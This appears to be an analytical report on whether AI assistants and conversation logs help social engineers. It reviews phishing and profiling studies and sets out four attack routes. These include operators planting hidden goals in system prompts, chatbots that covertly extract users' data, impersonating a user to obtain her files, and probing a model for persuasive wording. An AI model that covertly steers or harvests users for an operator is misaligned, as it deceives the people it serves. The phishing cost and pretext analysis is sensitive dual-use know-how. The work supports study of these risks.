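# Profiling AI Assistants and Their Users for Social Engineering

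## The question and the terms it needs

Social engineering means using deception or pressure, rather than a technical attack, to get a target to act against its own interests or its owner's. For example, a caller might pose as a bank's fraud team and talk a customer into reading out a password, instead of guessing it with software. Fraudsters have long studied their targets beforehand, and language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, now do much of that studying cheaply from what people post in public. AI assistants built on those models create two further possibilities. People confide in them, so an attacker might learn about users from their conversations. The assistants also act on what people write to them, so an attacker might study an assistant's answers and then talk it into doing something it should refuse. The question is whether either possibility gives attackers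 anything they did not already have.

Maureen, an invented user, is the bursar of a small school. She restores old clocks and posts photographs of them on a hobby forum under her own name. Her mother is about to move into a care home, and Maureen once asked in a public local group how long the council takes to decide on funding. She has told an AI assistant more about both subjects, including a clock she cannot afford to finish, the name of the home and the monthly fee she cannot meet. At two one morning, she wrote to it that she had not slept and thought she was making a terrible mistake.

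An attacker who has read only the posts could offer her a scarce clock part, or send her a notice about care funding that appears to come from the council. Either would be spear phishing, a fraudulent message written for one particular person rather than sent unchanged to many. An attacker who has read the chats could pose as the care home, quote the right fee, and write on a bad night. The second attacker may not be better placed, because the posts already supply two workable stories. Only measurement can settle how much the extra detail adds.

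People can also try to exploit the assistant without emailing Maureen. Whoever writes its instructions could make it favour one lender when she asks about borrowing. A stranger who knows about her mother could pose as Maureen and ask the assistant for her files. Someone who has never heard of Maureen could question the assistant repeatedly until he finds the kind of argument that changes its answer.

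### The stages of a deception

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, divides most social engineering attacks into four stages. First, the attacker investigates the target, gathering information from social media, job sites and other online sources and looking for a weakness. In the planning stage, he picks a tactic and builds a pretext, an invented situation that gives the target a reason to cooperate. For Maureen, the pretext might be an unpaid deposit at the care home. Third, he contacts her and works to win her trust. Finally, he exploits that trust to take money or data, or to get into a computer system. Because Maureen pays a school's bills, he may be after her employer's money rather than her own savings.

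An attacker investigates the target to build a profile, then uses it to choose the pretext and word the message. Tailoring means changing a message to fit that profile.

In a live exchange, the stages merge. Du and colleagues describe a chatbot that plans a traveller's itinerary and, on hidden instructions, asks for financial details or contact numbers, supposedly to improve the service. The investigation is already a deception, because the traveller has handed over the details the attacker wanted.

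Official definitions imply that the victim is human. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms collects several wordings, each about tricking "someone" or deceiving "an individual". Some cover only the extraction of information such as a password, while the broadest also includes fraud and unauthorised access. Applying the term to a language model needs some justification, since a model has no savings and perhaps no interests. But its user and the business that runs it do have interests. If a stranger uses a convincing story to get Maureen's notes from an assistant, she loses what she would have lost if the same story had fooled a clerk. The words "or its owner's" in the definition cover such cases.

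### The parts of an assistant and the people around it

An assistant is built around a model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its makers then train it further on written conversations, in which the model writes one participant's lines. The *Model Spec* (2025), in which ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes how its models should behave, calls that participant the "assistant".

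A conversation, in this technical sense, is a list of messages, only some of which come from the user. The application labels each message with its source, and the model does not control these labels. The business that built the product writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that might set the assistant's tone, confine it to questions about care homes, or list services for it to mention. Other messages contain tool output, such as the text of a web page that the assistant has fetched. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools. As OpenAI acknowledges, they may not know that anything else exists.

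A system prompt can therefore contain a hidden goal, an aim for the assistant that nobody has told the user about. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover businesses that build on its models. In the 2025 document, OpenAI encouraged them to follow the same principles but did not require it, as long as they complied with its usage policies.

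Two stores of information can outlast the conversation. The log is the record of what the user and the assistant wrote to each other. Memory is a set of notes about the user that the assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Du and colleagues give location, occupation and preferences as examples of what it may store in plain text. An attacker could steal and read the log, but one who could alter memory might change what the assistant tells Maureen next month. The model does not necessarily work from the whole log. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant text, and the user may not know which parts are gone. A thief with the log could then have more of Maureen's history than the model does.

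An assistant involves four parties. The developer trains the model, the operator is the business that deploys the assistant and writes its system prompt, and the user talks to it. Everyone else is an outsider, including a thief with a stolen password and the writer of a web page that the assistant reads. OpenAI calls the business that builds on its models the "developer", where this report says "operator". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Anthropic's terms are easier to keep straight because they leave "developer" free to mean the company that trained the model. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

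The 2025 *Model Spec* gave OpenAI's instructions the most authority over the assistant, followed by the operator's and then the user's. When instructions conflicted, the higher-ranked one prevailed. Tool output and quoted text had no authority unless a higher instruction granted it. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, a change it described in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the 2025 scheme, an outsider has no authority to instruct the assistant, so he has to pose as someone who does or find wording that gets the assistant to comply anyway. Posing as someone else is at least conceivable, because the model has little besides text to judge by. According to OpenAI, in products that other businesses build on its models, the assistant cannot even tell whether there is an end user separate from the business.

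### What a profile contains

A profile is a set of beliefs, right or wrong, that somebody holds about a target in order to predict or influence it. Maureen's profile would include circumstances such as her job and her town. It would also include her lasting traits, her interests and her passing emotional state, which are easy to confuse but are better treated separately.

Traits change slowly, if at all. Maureen may be conscientious, or inclined to defer to officials. Her interests are what she cares about, the clocks and her mother's care, and they can last for months or decades. An emotional state may pass within hours. An attacker would use an interest to choose what a message is about, a trait to decide how to phrase it, and an emotional state to decide when to send it.

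Interest inference means working out what someone cares about from what they write, including interests they never state. For example, a run of questions about stair lifts and powers of attorney suggests an ageing relative, even if no message mentions one. Information about emotional state goes out of date sooner. A log stolen in March may hold a full record of how a user felt in February, but the thief learns little from it about how she will feel when his message arrives. Someone who can read the conversation as it happens does not have this problem. Studies showing that a program can infer hobbies from old text should therefore not count as evidence that it can catch a person at a weak moment.

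An attacker can also build a profile of a model from its outputs. The profile is a set of beliefs about which requests the model refuses and which wordings change its answer.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion gives the target reasons that bear on the decision, while manipulation bypasses or exploits the target's judgement. The line between them is sometimes hard to draw. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses some evidence that patients are likelier to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Suppose a surgeon thinks the operation is best for the patient and quotes the survival figure because it makes the patient likelier to agree.

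In the surgeon's defence, the figure is true and relevant, and one wording or the other has to come first. The encyclopedia counters with an analogy. Passengers on a packed train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, people cannot help accidentally influencing each other by means other than reason, but this does not by itself justify doing so on purpose.

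Theories of manipulation disagree about the surgeon. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance through an influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. The surgeon's choice of wording fits that description well. Others treat manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. The patient's belief is true, so on their view the verdict depends on whether the patient gives the survival figure more weight than it deserves. Still others treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, and on their view the surgeon does not manipulate the patient. None of these theories covers everything that people ordinarily call manipulation, since nagging and guilt trips are open and misdirection need not involve pressure. That is the reason for the loose phrase "bypassing or exploiting", which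 covers both open pressure and misdirection but leaves some cases undecided.

Tailoring is not in itself manipulation. A bookshop that tells Maureen about a good book on clocks because she is interested in them gives her a relevant reason to buy it. A lender manipulates her if it times an offer for her worst night because she will think less clearly then, even if every word of the offer is true. Not all manipulation is social engineering, either. The surgeon's wording may be manipulative, but the surgeon is not trying to get the patient to act against the patient's own interests.

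### The four routes

With these terms, the attempts on Maureen and her assistant sort into four routes.

| Route | Who is profiled | From what | Who is manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceive the user elsewhere | The user | Conversation logs, including stored memory | The user, by email, telephone or other means |
| 2. Steer the user through the assistant | The user | The conversation as it happens, and memory | The user, inside the chat |
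| 3. Influence the assistant through facts about its user | The user | Logs, memory or public posts | The assistant |
| 4. Persuade the model | The model | Its own outputs | The assistant |

The routes require attackers in different positions. To deceive Maureen by email, an attacker must be able to read her log but needs no control over the assistant. Steering her inside the chat requires influence over what the assistant writes, which an operator has from the start. Du and colleagues point out that attackers can distribute deceptive chatbots through public catalogues such as OpenAI's GPT Store, and an attacker who does so becomes the operator.

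Route 3 starts from facts about Maureen, as route 1 does, but the assistant is the one deceived. The facts might help a stranger impersonate her or write a document that looks as though it belongs among her papers. Route 4 requires no knowledge of any user.

One attack can combine routes. The itinerary chatbot steers a traveller into disclosing a telephone number (route 2), and somebody could later use the stored conversation to prepare a fraudulent call (route 1).

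### When a route counts as new

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can obtain information from a system or influence it. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines it similarly, as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Before Maureen started using an assistant, an attacker could gather information from her posts and influence her through her inbox and telephone. The assistant adds a log and a memory to read, as well as a system prompt, a chat window and any number of web pages through which an attacker can influence what it writes.

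Almost any added feature enlarges an attack surface in this sense, so the fact that assistants enlarge it settles very little. A stricter test has three parts, and a route is new only if it passes all of them:

1. The attacker gains access that he lacked.
2. What he learns raises his success above that of an untailored attempt.
3. Public posts would not have served him as well.

Suppose a thief's malware already copies everything on Maureen's laptop, including her chats. If he then obtains the same chats from the assistant's servers, he fails the first part.

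Testing the second part requires keeping the writer and the channel the same and varying only the information about the target. If a language model writes a scam with personal details and a human writes one without them, a difference in success may come from the model's prose rather than the profile.

The third part needs another group of targets, who receive messages based only on public posts. The result will probably vary by person. If someone posts nothing, an attacker has no public substitute for the log, but Maureen has already posted about her hobby and her main worry.

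A route that fails the test can still do serious harm, but it would be a familiar fraud carried out in a new way, and defenders could start with the precautions they already have. When the target is a model, the untailored attempt is a stock argument that an attacker could try on any model. The equivalent of a person's public posts is anything the public can read about that particular model, including its developer's published rules and other people's accounts of how it behaves.

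## How attackers profile people from public posts

An attack that uses only public posts is the baseline for judging any attack that uses chat logs. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, timed themselves as they researched four people online and wrote each of them a tailored email. This took about 34 minutes per person by hand, and their software did the same job for roughly four cents. At that price, an attacker can afford to profile almost anyone. How much a profile raises the attacker's chances of success is much less clear, because most experiments change the writing, the story and the personal details together.

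### From posts to a profile

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) collected up to 20 recent posts from each of 200 randomly chosen public Instagram accounts, for a total of 3,268 posts spread over a year. A model described the pictures in words so that the software could use them along with the captions. The software then extracted five kinds of context from the posts: location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events. It wrote an email that combined one kind of context with one of seven familiar kinds of deception, such as impersonation or a tempting offer, and imitated the target's writing style.

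Maureen's posts would supply most of this. Those in the local group reveal her town, those on the forum reveal her interest in clocks, and her question about care funding reveals a relationship and an upcoming event. Sentiment, the closest of the five to an emotional state, is harder to judge because a worried post may be weeks old when the attacker reads it.

The researchers also asked how many posts an attacker needs. They measured entropy, used here to mean how varied a text's words are, on a scale from 0 (one word repeated) to 1 (every word equally common). Entropy rose steeply over the first three posts and flattened after the fifth. By the tenth, each further post added less than 0.01. The main kinds of thing people mentioned levelled off at about the same point, and the researchers concluded that 10 to 15 posts are enough.

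That conclusion is a little premature. In the same analysis, each extra post still named about 0.6 new people, places or organisations on average, with no sign of running out. An eleventh post could still name the care home, even if the first ten may be enough to show what sort of life Maureen leads.

Very little of this material reached the 17,916 emails that five models wrote. A profile held eight or nine named things on average, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of which the models had made up. The emails included only one or two true details about the person. The experiment is therefore informative about emails that mention a hobby or a recent trip, but much less so about what an attacker could do with thorough knowledge of someone.

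### How accurate the profiles are

In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) ran their profiling software on the LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 participants, at about $0.16 each, and asked every participant to check the result. Of the facts the software extracted, such as jobs and qualifications, 97.9 per cent were correct, and it found 96.6 per cent of the facts available. Participants also rated its inferences about things they had not stated outright, including their interests and career direction, giving an average score of 4.73 out of 5.

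People can be generous when judging descriptions of themselves, so a second test in the same study is more informative. Participants answered 12 questions by ranking four options drawn from their own profiles, and the software tried to predict each ranking. It got the first choice right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Casoria and Romano compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of the six possible pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A perfect match scores 1 and guessing averages 0.

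The software did best on questions about communication style, with a tau of 0.54, and worst on interests, with 0.23. This means it ordered about 77 per cent of pairs correctly for communication style and 62 per cent for interests, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So it could list a person's interests to that person's satisfaction, but it was only modestly better than chance at telling which of them would draw the person in, which is what an attacker needs to know. Nobody in this study received an attack, and people's answers on a questionnaire may not predict whether they would click on a link.

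These 14 people had volunteered, so their identities were already known. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested the harder task of starting with only an email address. In tests on people with personal websites or blogs, its software settled on the right name only 51 per cent of the time. The topic it then chose for the email suited the profile it had found in 85.5 per cent of cases, but suited the actual person in only 50.5 per cent, because the profile often belonged to someone else.

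Heiding and colleagues report a much better figure, judging 88 per cent of their automated profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8 per cent were thin but about the right person, and 4 per cent were about the wrong one. However, their participants had given their university affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made even people with common names easy to find. A fraudster has the same advantage if they already know that Maureen is the bursar of a particular school, but not if they have only bought a list of addresses.

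### How suspicious the messages look

For ethical reasons, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested their emails on 70 people recruited online rather than on the Instagram users. Each person saw three fraudulent emails and two harmless ones. For half the group, the fraudulent emails were written by the models, and for the other half they were real phishing emails from an industry database. On a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious), participants rated the generated emails 2.75 on average and the real phishing emails 4.44.

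The harmless emails scored 3.11 among the people who saw generated phishing, so the generated phishing looked slightly less suspicious than they did. This is less alarming than it sounds because the harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and old office mail may seem odd to strangers reading it out of context. The real phishing came from reports to the database, so a person or filter had already caught it, and the sample probably contains a disproportionate number of clumsy attempts.

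A more serious limit is that the raters were not the people profiled. They could see that an email looked personal but could not tell whether its details were true, and false details would make the email look ridiculous to its target. The test also could not measure the unease a target might feel on finding that a stranger knows too much. It used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and current models would presumably write at least as well.

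The researchers argue that the generated emails' advantage comes mainly from social media context, not fluency. They cite scores that a panel of models gave the full set of emails. The panel found personalisation in 75 to 92 per cent of the generated emails, compared with 8.6 per cent of the real phishing emails, a far wider gap than for features such as a clear call to action. But the panel also judged nearly all the generated emails to be naturally written, against 51 per cent of the real ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of context from that of fluency.

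In a pilot study of fraudulent text messages, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) used the targets themselves as raters, rather than uninvolved people. Participants ranked messages based on their own details from most to least convincing. They often found GPT-4's messages more convincing than human ones, particularly when the message was about a job. However, they had agreed to take part and were already thinking about deception as they read.

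### Experiments that counted clicks

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing, and sent them phishing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. One group got ordinary spam, reworded until email programs would accept it, and 12 per cent clicked on the link. The click rate was 54 per cent for an email written by human experts, 54 per cent for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that the researchers had first checked and touched up.

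With groups this small, the true rate for automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The gap between 12 per cent for spam and 54 per cent for automated emails is too wide to be due to chance, but it does not measure the value of a profile, because the two kinds of email differed in their prose and story as well as in the information they contained about the reader.

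Maroni found the same pattern. Eight of 28 people who received a personalised email clicked, compared with one of 28 in a group assigned a generic one. The two groups came from different sources and got their emails about three weeks apart, which further weakens the comparison.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) describes a far larger experiment, run as part of a German university's phishing training with 7,741 employees. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, read the first five results, wrote a short profile, picked a plausible sender from a prepared list and composed an email. It found public information about 4,010 people. Most of them received an automated personalised email, while a few hundred of them and the rest of the staff received one of two generic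 emails. A researcher also personalised 100 emails by hand.

Published accounts of the result disagree. In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where Czybik works, gives the increase as three times in the headline and 2.4 times in the text. The figures differ mostly because they compare different rates. Dividing the paper's 10.0 per cent click rate for automated emails by the 4.1 per cent for the hand-written generic email gives 2.4. However, the 10.0 per cent is 330 clicks out of 3,310 emails sent, whereas the paper's generic rates count only emails delivered. The paper also gives a figure of 2.74, which matches the rate for all personalised emails, including those written by hand, divided by the rate for all generic ones.

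Among people whose email was delivered, 330 of 3,177 (10.4 per cent) clicked on an automated personalised email and 144 of 3,653 (3.9 per cent) clicked on a generic one, a ratio of 2.6. This ratio overstates the effect of personalisation because everyone who got a personalised email had some presence on the web, while 85 per cent of those who got a generic one had none. People without a web presence may be less active at work, and some of their accounts may have been dormant.

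The researchers had also sent the generic emails to a random sample of 547 people with public information, of whom 32 (5.9 per cent) clicked. Among people with public information, the gain is therefore about 1.8 times, though the number of clicks is small enough that the data would fit anything from roughly 1.25 to 2.5 times.

| Public information about the recipient | Clicks on automated personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio |
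|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Moderate | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with some | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| None | (not sent) | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | |

Surprisingly, personalised emails worked worst on the people with the richest profiles, for whom personalisation added less than one percentage point to the click rate. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long profiles poorly, paraphrasing and drifting off the subject, whereas short profiles would have kept them to a few concrete facts. They measured some drift, but the median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 0.17 for the richest profiles and 0.18 for the others, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate.

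These people clicked on generic emails about as often as anyone else with a web presence, so general wariness doesn't explain this well either. The personalised emails were mostly conference invitations and proposals to collaborate. Well-known academics may get so many of these that they have learned to ignore them, though the study did not test this.

The university warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the experiment's click rates. It also let the emails bypass its spam filter, which could have raised the rates, but the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. The researchers used small models running on their own hardware, so an attacker with better models might get more clicks.

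### What 10,000 messages would cost

Czybik and colleagues spent about $20 on web searches and, at rental prices, $100 on computing to produce 4,010 emails, or $0.03 each. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, all with some public information, and every email arrives. At the like-for-like rates:

- generic emails would get 5.85 per cent of 10,000, or 585 clicks;
- personalised emails would get 10.39 per cent, or 1,039 clicks;
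- the difference is 454 extra clicks;
- personalisation costs 10,000 × $0.03 = $300;
- each extra click costs $300 ÷ 454, or about $0.66.

With the generic click rate for the whole university (3.94 per cent) instead, the gain would be 645 extra clicks at 47 cents each. For people with the richest profiles, it would be about 87 extra clicks at $3.45 each, but the $3.45 figure is based on only ten generic clicks and could easily be far off.

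Whether 66 cents is a good price for an extra click depends on what a click is worth, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, the median rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, and that a successful fraud brings in $136. A click is then worth about $3.20, nearly five times what the extra one costs. At their lowest assumed rate, 0.6 per cent, a click would be worth about 82 cents, and personalisation would barely pay for itself.

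The attacker could also write to more people. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about one cent, mostly to replace web domains that spam filters now block. Each additional click from generic email then costs roughly 17 cents, well below 66 cents. Cheap personalisation therefore matters most to an attacker with a short list of targets, such as someone trying to get into one particular school, who cannot make up for a poor click rate by emailing more people.

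None of this includes the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, or about $16,120 at an engineer's wage. If a click is worth $3.20, an attacker would need around 14 campaigns of 10,000 emails to recover that cost from the gain due to personalisation. Someone who bought or copied a finished tool, or had an AI agent write one, would need far fewer campaigns.

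### Where the gain comes from

People may click more often because the messages are better written, tell a more believable story or draw on knowledge of the target. The experiments give some basis for guessing how much each factor contributes.

Fluent prose alone does not seem to raise click rates much. Of the two generic emails that Czybik and colleagues sent, GPT-4o wrote one, about a staff survey, and people wrote the other, about a password reset. Across the university, 3.7 per cent clicked on the model's email and 4.1 per cent on the human one. The comparison is imperfect because the emails had different subjects. Still, if good prose were enough to double the click rate, the effect should have shown up here.

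The evidence that the story, or pretext, matters is stronger. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the human experts invited everyone to apply for the same research project, supposedly led by an eminent academic, with a deadline and a limited number of places. The project spanned several disciplines so that it would suit most people at a university. The invitation contained far less about the reader than the automated emails did, but both got clicks from 54 per cent of recipients.

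In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link displayed in an unintended format. Those emails had a click rate of 72 per cent, which leaves about five clicks among the other 13. Without the formatting error, the experts might have done somewhat worse than the software, but they would still have done much better than the spam.

*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, supports the same conclusion. In a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services company, emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail may make readers suspicious. Its benchmark for generic emails came from past campaigns, but this does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of tailoring.

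Personal details probably make a good story somewhat more convincing. In a study by Heiding and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the people who received automated emails mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting them, compared with about 20 per cent for the expert email and none for the spam. Maroni found that seven of 14 people clicked when the topic matched their interests, and one of 14 when it did not. The matches were not assigned at random, though. A topic was more likely to match when the person had an active profile that the software could find, and people who are active online may click more anyway.

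Maroni's software addressed five people by the wrong name, and none of them clicked. If they had been as likely to click as the people it named correctly, the chance of no clicks would have been about one in eight.

The hand-written emails in the German experiment are the best evidence that using a detail well matters more than having many. A senior phishing researcher spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, with the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the software. Of 99 recipients, 24 clicked, more than twice the automated rate. If a person can do this with five web pages, the small models in this experiment had enough facts but used them poorly. A fraudster who also gave the software Maureen's chat log might gain very little.

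Feelings are the least studied of the possible causes. The Instagram study included sentiment among its five kinds of context and exploiting grief, stress or joy among its seven kinds of deception, but nobody in that study received an email about their own life. The click experiments did not measure how recipients felt beforehand. In a survey that only 19 people completed, those who had clicked on automated personalised emails in the German experiment reported feeling little pressure. If that is typical, the emails worked by looking relevant rather than alarming.

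Other researchers have studied emotion in phishing without profiling the targets. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness (2025)* describes a year-long experiment in which more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails that varied in emotional cues and personalisation. Culverhouse College of Business' *Don't Take the Bait* reports a study by Chuan Tian and Greg Bott, who found that people are more likely to click on dangerous links when they feel strong emotions such as fear or excitement. An attacker can exploit this by sending everyone the same frightening message, without knowing how any of them already feels.

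No study covered here isolates the effect of knowing a target's emotional state. A study that did would have to infer people's moods from what they write, then send the same message to some of them when their mood fits and to others at a random time. Until that is done, it is only a plausible guess that attackers benefit from reading moods in posts. Trials of political and consumer persuasion, where fraud is not the aim, are another way to test how much a profile helps.

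### What attackers are known to do

Casoria and Romano list eight documented cases of real attackers profiling people, including North Korean state hackers and the group that breached the MGM casinos. In five cases, the attackers worked out who held which job and then, for example, approached employees with fake job offers or phoned help desks. They analysed how their targets behaved in only two cases. This fits the experiments fairly well, since knowing a person's job is often enough to choose a believable story.

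Fraud against the general public can work without even that. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) described a network, probably based in or around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Its members invented dating profiles and investment experts, translated messages to and from their targets, and produced images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI divides their method into making contact, stirring up emotion and extracting money. To stir up emotion, they used romantic language, promises of guaranteed returns, demands for secrecy and bonuses about to expire.

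According to OpenAI's account, the network studied dating profiles to make its own fake ones convincing. The account doesn't describe anyone using ChatGPT to profile a target. It mostly documents scripted deception, in which the scammers used a model to translate, write copy and produce forgeries. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some targets lost thousands of dollars each, although OpenAI could not verify the losses.

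The scammers may still have looked up their victims by other means, since OpenAI could see only what they did with ChatGPT. Some also kept up long romantic conversations, in which a lonely person is likely to reveal more than they would in a forum post.

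## What conversation logs reveal and who can read them

Over months, people tell an assistant about their work, health and families, often in more detail than they would post publicly. The phishing experiments raise some doubt about how much this would help an attacker, because personalised emails worked worst on the people with the richest public profiles. But a conversation log might contain more useful facts than a public profile, as well as more of them. An attacker might also be unable to get access to even a very revealing log.

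### What people tell an assistant

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for copies of their complete histories, 1.24 million messages in all. Using a language model, they found personal information in 34.5 per cent of the messages. Half the users had disclosed personal information within the first 14 per cent of their history, and disclosures continued at a fairly steady rate after that.

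Job and education made up a quarter of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits 19 per cent, and mental state, personality and mood 12 per cent. People rarely stated their age or gender outright. The model classified just under 2 per cent, about 8,000 messages, as account credentials. If even a fraction of those messages contain working passwords, a thief could do more damage with the passwords than with any profile.

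The total is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers told the model that sorted the messages to assume people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. A question from Maureen about care fees would count as personal even if she were asking for a neighbour but didn't say so.

A reader of Maureen's log would hardly need to infer what she cares about or what she wants done about it, because she has asked how to repair a particular clock and how to cover a particular fee. This may be a log's main advantage over public posts. Casoria and Romano's software listed people's interests well from public pages but ranked them poorly. A log shows which subjects someone returns to week after week, but none of the studies here tests whether that produces a better ranking or a better lure.

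### Inference from redacted logs

Companies and researchers who share logs usually remove names and other identifying details first. Zaman and Garimella tested how well this protects people. For 1,057 users who had each written more than ten messages, they had the model Llama-3.3-70B remove the messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to work out each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

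They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision, the share of people labelled as women who were women, was 0.76. Recall, the share of women whom the model labelled as women, was 0.50. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, or 2 × 0.76 × 0.50 ÷ (0.76 + 0.50), which is about 0.60. It falls closer to the lower of the two numbers, so labelling only the few most obvious cases does not produce a high score. The overall figure for each attribute is the average of its groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size.

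| Attribute | Always giving the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The score for country is impressive, but language made part of the task easy, since Brazilians, for example, tend to write in Portuguese. The researchers may also have left place names in the text. In their introduction they describe removing them, but in their methods section they use that step only for counting disclosures. If the names stayed in, a mention of Lagos would have revealed the country. On age, the language model, Llama-3.3, barely beat a conventional classifier, but it is old by now and a newer model might do better.

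The model often settled on a gender or country within the first 5 per cent of a user's history. The gender result is less impressive because two thirds of the users were men, so guessing male for every user would have been right about two thirds of the time without using the history at all.

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, or 46 per cent, which the paper rounds up to half. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed only 53 per cent of Pakistanis and 75 per cent of Nigerians in the right country, and often took the others for Americans or Britons. In its explanations, it associated technical subjects with men and Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with young people. These explanations fit the errors, though a model's stated reasons do not always reflect how it reached its answers.

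If Maureen is in her fifties and asks for help with spreadsheets, a model that infers demographics from her log might well describe a man of thirty. An attacker with the unredacted log would not be misled for long, because it would show her name at the bottom of a letter she had asked the assistant to draft. Demographic inference therefore matters most to people who hold logs without names, such as researchers or advertisers, and adds little for a thief who can read the full text.

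For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google Search and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best F1 for age (0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches did best on gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches on religion (0.83). Several of the gaps are small for a group of this size, such as the one on gender, where ChatGPT logs scored 0.88. Chats therefore seem about as revealing as a search history, at least for facts that fit into categories. The comparison did not cover the facts that make a good pretext, such as the name of a care home or a fee someone cannot pay. Chats would presumably reveal more of those, because people write them in full sentences rather than keywords.

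### Personality

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained small text classifiers to sort people into three levels of each personality trait. The classifiers beat chance in several cases but not consistently. They were 44 per cent more accurate than the baseline on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection.

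That 44 per cent is a relative gain, so if guessing were right one time in three, the classifier would be right 48 per cent of the time. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews report on the same research (Desmarais, 2026), gives a top accuracy of 60 per cent. Even at its best, the method would misjudge two people in five. An attacker who wrote to Maureen in a tone chosen for a deferential person would often have chosen wrongly.

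Larger models have not clearly solved the problem. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three of them, including GPT-4.1 Mini, on transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The models had limited success in matching the interviewees' own answers to personality questionnaires, though newer models may do better.

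What logs reveal also depends on who controls the assistant's questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that a chatbot judged personality best when it drew the user out and worst when it served as an ordinary assistant. Someone who steals a log of requests about recipes and spreadsheets has only what the user happened to say, but an operator can have the assistant draw the user out.

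### Sensitive facts and passing moods

Conversations about mental health are a harder case, because people expect to talk about themselves in them. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one model play 240 people seeking support, each with a profile drawn from a US health survey, and a second model play the chatbot. A model that saw only the conversation then tried to recover 21 facts about each person, with up to three guesses per fact.

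In the worst case, it recovered 15 of the 21 facts, including that the person was 43, was married with a child, had a master's degree, worked in a hospital, and had an anxiety disorder and depression. It got 11 on the first guess. On average, it recovered 8.5 facts per conversation with three guesses and 6.9 with one, even though the user wrote only about 12 messages.

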